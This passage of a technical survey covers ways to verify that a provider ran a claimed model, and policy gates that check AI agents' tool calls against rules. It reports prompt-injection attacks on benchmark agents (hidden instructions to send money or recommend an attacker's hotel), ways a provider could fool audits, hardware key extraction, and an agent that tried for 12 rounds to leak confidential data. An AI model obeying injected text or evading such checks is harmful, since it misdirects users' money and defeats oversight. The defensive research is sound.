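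The integer version can behave differently from the original. *Sable* reports that, for its integer version of the language model Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 8.3 percent higher. Many such differences are harmless, and integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. For FlashProve, the most likely token differed at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of texts.

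Song objects that such proofs describe an integer stand-in for the floating-point model that companies serve. If the two models give different answers, an honest company can't prove its answer. The failure can also leak information, because it depends on values inside the model that were supposed to stay secret. Song proposes proving random samples of the floating-point calculation, within a tolerance for rounding.

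Sable avoids the mismatch by requiring the server to run the integer model. This is reasonable for the fraud score, because the department can make the integer version the agreed model. The department should then test that version, because an invoice that scored just below the limit with the original model may score just above it with the integer version.

### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving takes much longer than running the model. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use field elements of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more memory than the model. For a single training step on a model with 7 billion parameters, one prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fitted on one 80-gigabyte device only because the prover handled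 the layers one at a time.

The methods have improved quickly. In 2021, zkCNN applied sumcheck to networks that recognise images. In 2024, zkLLM proved the computations of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. When *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, producing a 183-kilobyte proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, then made proving more efficient for small models such as GPT-2.

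Newer systems often divide the proving work. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT gained nothing from more than 16 parallel threads, because the threads were waiting for memory. Their system, zkComposer, cuts the network into sections and proves them in parallel. Neighbouring sections share one commitment to the values that pass between them, so a prover can't change those values from one section to the next.

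The table gives published figures. The zkPyTorch entry comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which notes that the original paper describes no experimental setup.

| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | 2.4 s (7-billion-parameter model) | Under 200 kB |
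| zkGPT | GPT-2, probably 32 tokens | CPU server | 21.8 s | – | 101 kB |
| zkGPT, run by Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192-core server | 147.7 s | – | – |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | One CPU core | 150 s per token | – | – |
| NanoZK | One small layer (width 128) | One CPU | 94.2 s | 1.7 s for the attention part | 5.7 kB |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | CPU server | Up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT on the same hardware | – | – |
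| DeepProve | GPT-2, whole replies | CPU server | 0.34 s per token at best | 1 to 3.7 s | – |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | CPU server | 0.30 s per token | – | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s per token | – | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens at a time | One H100 GPU | 0.009 s per token, in batches of 24 | – | 18.8 MB |

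The systems differ in hardware, text length, precision and what they keep secret, so the rows do not form a ranking. In the two zkGPT rows, for example, the same system took nearly seven times as long for about twice as many tokens on a different machine. The NanoZK row covers a single layer much narrower than GPT-2's. Wang also gives 68 seconds for a full GPT-2 layer, but projected this from another company's GPU speed-ups. Attestable reported its own figures and labels them early results.

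Proof time is more informative when compared with the time the model itself takes. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 94.55 milliseconds for GPT-2's response to the 64 tokens, so zkGPT's proof took about 1,560 times as long. Proving in *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own integer model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. These ratios still have different baselines, since FlashProve's is a highly optimised server with eight GPUs.

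The systems also prove different statements. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including any random choices and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a given text. A looser setting covers every token of a reply, but a company could still cut the reply short without detection. However, FlashProve hides the model, handles a model with about 400 billion parameters (about 16 billion of them used for each token), and comes with a Lean proof that its protocol is sound. The Lean proof doesn't cover the programs that implement the protocol, which could have flaws of their own.

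The price and delay of proving are already tolerable for some payments. *Sable* estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and the supplier won't notice a delay of a minute and a half. A chat service with millions of users couldn't accept that price or that delay. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes systems such as DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary servers.

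Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype, in November 2026. There is some demand for a finished product. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which model version is running would let an auditor confirm that outside testers evaluated that version, and would help developers detect tampering by their own staff.

### Proving that a payment follows the rules

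Gabbay proposes that an agent attach a policy proof, called a *certificate of validity*, to its action to show that the payment is allowed, which a proof of inference doesn't establish. The certificate identifies the policy, the proposed action and the approved settings for checking. It also contains any public data the checker needs and a succinct proof that there exist private data satisfying the policy's equations.

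Suppose the bank agrees to make only payments that fit the department's budget. The public data could be the payment of 1,200 euros and a commitment to the ledger, while the 700 euros stay private. The bank checks the certificate against the policy it has approved and refuses the payment if the check fails, so an agent can't use a proof for an easier policy. The bank must also require that the commitment be to the latest ledger, or the agent could spend the same 1,300 euros twice.

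This certificate takes far less computation to produce than a proof of inference when the policy depends only on the action and a few recorded facts. The budget rule takes about a dozen equations, while a model like Qwen2.5-32B performs roughly 32 billion multiplications for each token. The certificate also works regardless of which model or person proposed the payment.

The saving disappears if the rule itself refers to a model. "Pay only if the agreed model gives a fraud score below 0.2" requires proving the model's inference as well as the comparison. If the bank is allowed to see the figures, it can add 700 and 1,200 itself and needs no proof. The certificate is most useful when the figures are private or the calculation is long, such as a total over a million ledger rows.

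The same choice arises with training. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning, and a training run may have thousands of steps. Another system proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of steps. For a model with 13 billion parameters, such an audit took 131 seconds on 512 tokens. Namazi and colleagues link a model to an authorised dataset without proving each training step, and report proofs in under a second. An auditor who needs to check the training steps themselves would still need the slower kind of proof.

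Gabbay's paper presents the mathematics and a plan but reports no measurements of a working system. Somebody still has to build the compiler that turns policies into equations, and it will be part of the trusted base. If the compiler translated "at most 2,000" as "at most 20,000", the bank would receive valid certificates for payments far over the budget.

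## Cheaper evidence that a model ran as claimed

Producing a Sable proof takes at least 41 times as long as running the model, which is too slow for a busy service. Three other ways to check a fraud score take less computation but guarantee less than a full proof. The department can run the model again, inspect random parts of the provider's calculation, or rely on hardware that reports which software it runs.

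### Running the model again

An auditor who has the model can feed it the same input and compare the answers. But the answers may differ even if the model ran as claimed, because floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

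A GPU splits long sums into blocks, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests the server is handling. Different splits round differently, which matters most when two tokens are almost tied for most likely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely token.

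Their own method measures how far an answer departs from the auditor's calculation. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and many servers add random noise to the scores and output the token with the highest result. If the provider and the auditor agree on the seed that generates the noise, an honest provider has almost no choice about which token to output. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is usually much faster than generating the answer, and adds the same noise. If the auditor's top token then scores 8.3 and the provider's token scores 8.1, the penalty is 0.2, and if the tokens match, the penalty is zero. The auditor averages the penalties and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

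More than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method could tell an honest provider from one that had compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance). Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the standard score could not reliably detect a slightly raised sampling temperature when honest providers could use either of two GPU types, but it could when the auditor's hardware matched the provider's. A single fraud score is a few tokens long, so the department would have to combine the scores from many invoices to detect a compressed model.

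Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, which expose 4-bit compression after two tokens. But fingerprints don't show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write its own answer, run the model over it and send genuine fingerprints.

A tolerance can also let errors through. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, inserted known faults into the calculations of a small 8-bit model and ran seven checks. Four of the five faults in the final scaling and rounding step passed every check. Each changed a result by at most the gap between two neighbouring numbers in the format. Correct programs can differ by that much too, so a tolerance that accepts those differences also accepts the faults.

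Chen restricts the model's scaling factors to powers of two, because multiplying by these causes no rounding at ordinary magnitudes. With this change, two GPU programs whose outputs had matched on none of eight test prompts produced identical text on all eight, at three model sizes. The models' perplexity changed by less than half a percent.

### Making the numbers match exactly

If honest runs always agree to the last bit, the auditor needs no tolerance. Fixing the order of the additions is one way to achieve this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a program that serves language models. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the new mode always produced one. The new mode was 34 percent slower on average, compared with 61.5 percent for the first version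 of the method, from Thinking Machines Lab. Related modes are now in production at DeepSeek and in the serving program vLLM, according to *Vosti* (2026).

Later systems reduce the computation needed by doing the careful calculation only where it matters. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, replays it in a fixed order and rolls back if a token differs. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only near-ties, which were 15 and 19 percent of steps for two models. For auditors with different hardware, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical results for a model's linear layers on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by running the model on integers, whose sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow.

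The other way is to leave the serving software unchanged and record what determines the order in which numbers are added. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary serving software gives identical results if the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stay the same. The only random results came from a routine in which parallel threads add their numbers in whatever order they finish. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to log just one extra integer each time it runs the model.

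The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya's emulator runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced the results of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit, mostly for single blocks of a small Qwen model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did the same for matrix multiplications on three GPU generations. An exact comparison also stops a provider from hiding messages or extra work in differences that it blames on rounding.

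### How many answers to check

Each rerun uses about as much computation as the original pass through the model, so auditors usually check a sample. If a provider cheats on a share q of its answers and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a provider cheats on 5 percent of its answers, an auditor who checks 60 answers at random has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of catching at least one false answer. This calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false answer and that the provider commits to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

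If a provider cheats on one answer in 1,000, an auditor who checks 60 answers has only a 6 percent chance of catching it and would need to check about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. Sampling is therefore good evidence of how a provider usually behaves but poor evidence about a particular payment, which matters because a thief may need only one false fraud score.

### Opening random parts of the calculation

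A client can also check part of a calculation without running the model. Each value inside a simple neural network is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, passed through a fixed function. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, assumes that the developer has published a commitment to the weights. Each query then goes as follows:

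1. The server runs the model and sends the answer, along with a commitment to every intermediate value.
2. The client sends a random number. It selects one output value, one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the query.
3. The server opens each value on this path, all the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The client recomputes each weighted sum and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

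The client follows a path because isolated checks can easily miss a substitution. In the experiments, two models often had similar values in early layers and differed mainly in later ones. A path also links the answer to the actual query.

The table compares the protocol with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. The times come from the same machine.

| | Opening a random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Server's extra time | 5.8 ms to commit, plus 0.007 ms per opening | 388.3 s |
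| Size of the proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Client's checking time | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

The server saves time because it only hashes its intermediate values, whereas zkLLM proves every step of the arithmetic. But the formal guarantee, called *other-model soundness*, applies only when the server runs a substantially different model and commits truthfully to that model's values. This fits the common worry that a provider will substitute a cheaper model to save money. In tests, the values of Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed measurably on every path, and attempts to forge matching values failed on all of about 3.5 million paths.

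A server could make its forgery harder to detect by altering only one value. In a layer with 4,096 values, a random path finds the change with a probability of at most 1 in 4,096, and the client would need about 12,300 independent paths to find it 95 percent of the time. Protecting language models against every kind of forgery this way remains an open problem. The client again needs a tolerance for rounding. The openings also reveal weights and intermediate values, so the method can't be used for secret models without adding zero-knowledge proofs.

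*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines sampling with cryptographic proofs. The server divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values at the boundaries. It then proves the first and last chunks and a random selection of the rest. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all of them. For Llama-2-70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

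Three of those five chunks were chosen at random from 161 candidates, so a single false chunk has a 3 in 161 (1.9 percent) chance of being selected. By the formula above, 37 independent audits would find the same fault half the time, and 160 would find it 95 percent of the time.

The random choice must come from outside the provider, because with the Fiat–Shamir transformation the provider could keep retrying until the selection misses the forged values. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. Even if each selection had a 95 percent chance of catching the forgery, the provider would need only 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second. They propose that an outside service record one set of commitments per request before anyone announces the random number.

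### Hardware that reports its software

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, which is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program's memory. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, describe how a user obtains an attested answer:

1. The user encrypts the query with a key that belongs to the protected area.
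2. The program inside decrypts the query, loads the model and computes the answer.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains hashes of the query and the answer, a number used only once, and a *measurement*, which is a hash of the program.
4. The user checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the measurement is on a list of approved programs.

The number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The model's parameters are usually stored in separate files, so the approved program should also check their hash before loading them.

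Attestation works with ordinary floating-point models and keeps both the query and the parameters private. Chan and colleagues cite an overhead of about 15 percent for Nvidia's H100. The user has to trust the manufacturer's design, the secrecy of the keys inside the chips and the approved program. If any of these fails, the user cannot tell a false report from a true one.

Physical attacks are a serious problem here, because the provider who might want to cheat often has access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Whoever holds such a key can sign false reports about what a machine is running. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia GPUs attached to those processors. Two other attacks that autumn, WireTap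 and Battering RAM, broke similar protections on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

That reply is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears other tenants, but it does little to reassure one who distrusts the data centre. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

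### Results that stand unless someone objects

Checking takes less computation if it happens only when somebody disputes a result. In *TAO*, by Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), a provider puts down a deposit and publishes a commitment to its input and output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands and the provider gets paid. A challenger who reruns the model and gets a result that differs too much can open a dispute. The provider then divides the calculation into parts and commits to the values between them. The challenger names the first part with a wrong output, and the process repeats on that part. After 11 to 13 rounds of halving, a single operation remains. Either a worst-case bound on rounding error decides the dispute, or a committee reruns the operation and votes. The loser forfeits its deposit.

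TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent. A dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model. The committee checks the result against limits based on differences measured on four types of GPU. For language models, these limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. In the tests, no attack succeeded against them, and they never led to a dispute with an honest provider. Under the worst-case bounds alone, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. The tests used 32-bit numbers, although companies usually serve language models with 16 bits or fewer.

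*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a similar procedure for a client that queries two servers. If at least one server is honest, the client can identify an honest one in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the model's size.

Chan and colleagues add attestation so the user gets a provisional answer immediately. Others can still challenge the answer, and the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof for a random selection of fewer than 1 percent of answers. These checks would limit the damage from a stolen hardware key, but the company has tested the design only in simulations. The provider would probably also have to serve an integer version of the model.

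Deposits deter a provider only if they are large enough. Suppose cheating gains G if it goes undetected, the chance of detection is p, and a caught provider loses L. Chan and colleagues' condition for deterrence is

(1 − p)G < pL.

With a 5 percent chance of detection, a provider that saves one cent by using a cheaper model must stand to lose more than 19 cents for cheating to be unprofitable. If it can earn 1,150 euros from one false fraud score, it must stand to lose more than 21,850 euros. Someone also has to check the results, and few outsiders can rerun the model because most aren't allowed to see the invoices.

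### Which evidence to ask for

If the department can undo a step, such as putting an invoice in the queue for manual review, it can act on an attested or unchallenged score and later rerun the model on a random sample of invoices. An occasional false score then wastes some of a clerk's time, and the reruns will expose a provider that cheats regularly.

The department needs stronger evidence for a bank transfer, and it needs that evidence before sending the money. If it has the model, the simplest check is to rerun it. Otherwise, a full proof costs 6.4 cents and takes a minute and a half, which is worthwhile for a payment of 1,150 euros. The department could also wait until the objection period ends, if it pays someone independent to rerun the model on that invoice. Attestation alone is enough only if the people who control the machine have nothing to gain from the payment.

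If the model is secret, the provider can't use public reruns or plain openings. A zero-knowledge proof such as FlashProve's is the safest choice if the provider can afford it. Attested hardware is cheaper and also hides the parameters, but the department then has to trust the manufacturer and anyone with access to the machine. The provider could instead let an auditor rerun a sample under a confidentiality agreement, in which case the department has to rely on the auditor's signature.

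## Checking actions against rules before they run

Even when a fraud score is reliable, the payment still has to be checked against the department's rules. Many gates do this themselves, without requiring the agent to prove anything. The agent proposes a call, the gate compares it with the rules and its own records, and the call runs only if the rules permit it.

### What a gate can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of any mechanism that watches a program step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

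- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. One example is "never pay an invoice before the warehouse clerk has signed for the goods". The gate records which deliveries the clerk has signed for and blocks payment for any others.

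No finite record can show a violation of the rule "eventually pay every valid invoice", because the agent could always pay an outstanding invoice tomorrow. A 30-day deadline would make the rule a safety property, but a gate that can only stop actions still couldn't make the agent pay. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a 2026 theory of gates for tool-using agents, describes later research on stronger monitors that can hold back an action and insert it afterward. A gate with access to the payment program could pay the overdue invoice itself.

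Another of Schneider's rules, that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, needs very little memory. The gate starts in a state that allows everything, and the first file read switches it to one that rejects every message. This would stop a hijacked agent from leaking the budget, but an honest agent could never write to a supplier after opening an invoice. A gate that records more about each call can be less restrictive.

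### Rules about the call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules. A rule might allow payments of at most 1,200 euros to the supplier's account ending in 41. The system looks first for a rule that forbids the call and then for one that allows it, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something else.

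Writing a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, but what the agent learns may include a prompt injection. An SMT solver therefore searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise the change takes effect at once. For example, lowering the limit to 1,150 euros needs no approval, but adding an account ending in 60 does, because the solver finds a newly allowed payment to that account. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval.

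Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. In the attacked runs, text that a tool returns contains instructions to do something else, such as sending money to a stranger. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and left task completion roughly unchanged. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steer the agent to another legitimate hotel. They also corrected the scores of a Slack attack that the benchmark counts as successful even when Progent blocks it.

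The 1.0 percent result, however, depended on how well the model wrote policies, because the test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the policy. It is therefore not evidence for the solver's guarantee. With the first policy and no updates, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. This review may be a tolerable burden, since only 6 percent of the updates were expansions.

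On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Progent works best when tools take structured arguments and the user's request is specific. A model can't infer a tight limit on amounts or accounts from a request like "deal with my invoices".

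### Rules about what happened before

A limit on single payments doesn't prevent an agent from paying 1,200 euros twice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that also checks earlier events. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to every later event it may have influenced.

The policy's author writes rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted text influenced it and it carries sensitive data. Suppose the agent opens a supplier's email, reads the department's budget and then tries to email an unknown address. The system has recorded that both the supplier's email and the budget influenced the new message, so the rule blocks it. If the agent had read only the budget, this rule would let the message through.

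Datalog evaluation always produces an answer on a finite set of facts, and FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. But an engine that must work out whether an action is allowed can enforce only rules simple enough to decide when the action is requested. This is one reason Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent to supply a proof instead.

FORGE's guarantee assumes that every relevant action passes through the gate and that the graph is accurate. An extra arrow only makes the gate stricter, but a missing one can hide the influence of a malicious email. Developers therefore have to instrument every place where the agent receives information or acts. The policy's author has to say which sources are untrusted, which data is sensitive and which tools have serious effects.

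Some requests identify their target only indirectly, for example "pay the oldest invoice". FORGE's rules then determine the right item from the list the tool returned and compare it with the agent's choice. An attacker could get round this by making the agent run a search that returns only the attacker's invoice, which would then be the oldest on the list. FORGE therefore blocks the action if applying the rules to any list the agent has seen gives a different item.

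A gate can also help an agent do its job. Palumbo and colleagues translated the rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into Datalog and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 164 customer-service tasks. With the gate, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for the shop, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. When the gate blocked a forbidden cancellation, it returned the reason, and the agent could often still finish the task correctly.

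Companies already use related policy engines for ordinary software. Amazon's policy language Cedar has a formally verified evaluation algorithm, according to Palumbo and colleagues. Customers can therefore rely on the algorithm to apply a policy as written, but the verification doesn't measure how often an attacker can misuse an agent within that policy. Cedar bases its decisions on who is asking, which groups they belong to and the attributes of the resource. It could enforce a total budget only if the department's software supplied the running total.

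### Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

Suppose the supplier's email claims its bank account has changed. An agent that reads the email may treat the claim as true, so some designs keep the email's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), one model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. A second model reads untrusted text, such as an email, but can't call tools. That text can supply values for the plan but can't add steps to it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the arguments came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that features left in the restricted Python, such as error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow, and it recommends a simpler language. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on the AgentDojo benchmark than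 filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text, with a modest drop in completed tasks.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, doesn't need a complete plan in advance. It works as follows:

1. Every piece of data carries a label that states whether its source is trusted and who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result.
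2. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask a separate model without tools to summarise it or extract a detail.
4. Before a call with serious consequences, the gate checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. Before a call that sends data, it checks that every recipient may read that data.

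An agent can forward three invoices to a clerk this way without reading them. Other tasks depend on the content, such as "if this email contains an invoice, put it in the payment queue". For these, FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but can't insert an account number or a new instruction into it.

Developers have to write code that labels each tool's results, and the policy's author has to decide which sources to trust and which calls are consequential. The confidentiality guarantee covers only data that the agent sends directly, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the confidential data.

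### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o completed without attacks, averaged over five runs.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

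The ordinary agent fell to 152 attacks when its actions went unchecked, but no attack succeeded against any of the agents when the checks were on. Costa and colleagues got these counts by reading the successes that AgentDojo reported and excluding, among others, attacks that only altered the agent's text and actions that the policy allowed. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy.

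Many of the lost banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to schedule a payment. The gate is supposed to block these, because it can't tell a genuine bill from an attacker's. The loss is serious for the invoice agent, whose job is mostly to act on documents that other people send. The department can recover some of these tasks if it pays only into the account named in the supplier's contract, because the email then has to supply only the amount.

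GPT-4o caused other failures by confusing variables or by fetching untrusted data it didn't need. In one Slack task, it asked for a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel. The ordinary agent did better on travel tasks because many travel tools are allowed to run even after the agent has read untrusted text. A stronger model narrows this gap, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

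Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce two sets of rules and compared them on the same benchmark. The first, from FIDES, blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. The second checks where each argument came from, so the agent may still pay an account the user named. In all the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request to GPT-4o after each batch of tool results. The figures are percentages, averaged over five rounds of 97 ordinary and 949 attacked runs.

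| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| A model selects the tools in advance | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
| FORGE with rules about arguments | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |

The rules about arguments stop about as many attacks as FIDES's rules and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. But the comparison is unfair to FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues applied its rules to AgentDojo's built-in agent. That agent reads tool results directly, so it couldn't use variables to keep working after fetching untrusted text.

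Even with the better gate, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it completed without one. Feedback helped less here than in customer service. When the gate refused a call in an ordinary run, the agent finished the task in only 36 of 151 cases.

Most of the 0.9 percent were attempts that the gate blocked but the benchmark still counted. In the other 10 cases, out of 4,745 attacked runs, an injection led the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer. The agent doesn't need a tool to recommend a hotel, so the gate had nothing to check. Without the repeated requests, the agent also booked an overpriced hotel in a few runs. The user had asked for a hotel on those dates, and the rules didn't cover price or rating.

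These tests don't show whether Progent or FORGE is better, because the attack success rates without any defence were different: 39.9 percent in the test by Shi and colleagues and 25.2 percent in the one by Palumbo and colleagues. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer agent may gain less from a gate. Shi and colleagues found that only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.5 percent with Progent. Even so, 6.8 percent is far too high for an agent that can move money.

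### Asking a solver about each action

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Executable Proof-Constrained Actions, which uses an SMT solver to check the action itself. The agent must state its action in a fixed format, such as the word "transfer" and an amount. A conventional program translates this into a formula and combines it with the current state and the safety rules. The action runs if all of these can be true at once, and the gate blocks it if they contradict each other.

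For the payment of 1,200 euros with a known fee of 150, the solver receives

spent = 700, new total = spent + 1,200 + 150, new total ≤ 2,000.

These three statements contradict each other, so the payment doesn't run.

This test works because every number is known in advance. If the bank could charge any fee f from 0 to 150 euros, the statements could all hold with f = 0, and the gate would allow a payment that might exceed the budget. When a value is unknown, the gate should instead check whether any permitted fee could take the total above 2,000. A fee of 101 euros would, so the gate should block the payment.

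Wu and colleagues tested the design on simulated transfers with a daily limit of 500. The attacking agents split a large transfer into small ones or tried to raise the limit without authority. The gate classified every sequence correctly for five models, while a sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs to score. A gate that checked each call in isolation was right half the time for four of the five models, and a language model judge was right 43 to 100 percent of the time. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge.

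In a second scenario, an agent tried for 12 rounds to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. One rule barred any session that had read the data from connecting to the public network. The agent read the database, failed to reach the public network and gave up, describing its position as a "catch-22".

Wu and colleagues present these as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a benchmark. The comparison mainly shows the value of keeping a running total, which a gate could do without a solver. The method requires tools with a small, fixed set of actions and effects that someone can describe exactly, and the policy's author has to anticipate every dangerous change of state. Wu and colleagues consider the design better suited to a short list of non-negotiable limits than to broad commercial rules.

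### Harmless steps and a harmful whole

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) object in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a gate can approve every action and still let an agent break the user's policy. In 22 of 60 runs, a live agent exceeded the user's consent by combining permitted steps. A guard that only compared actions with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that took the combination into account prevented all the violations.

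Gates that keep a record of earlier actions can deal with violations of this kind. In *Trident* (2026), a policy can store values from earlier results, and the gate updates them only after a tool succeeds. A failed transfer therefore needn't count against the budget.

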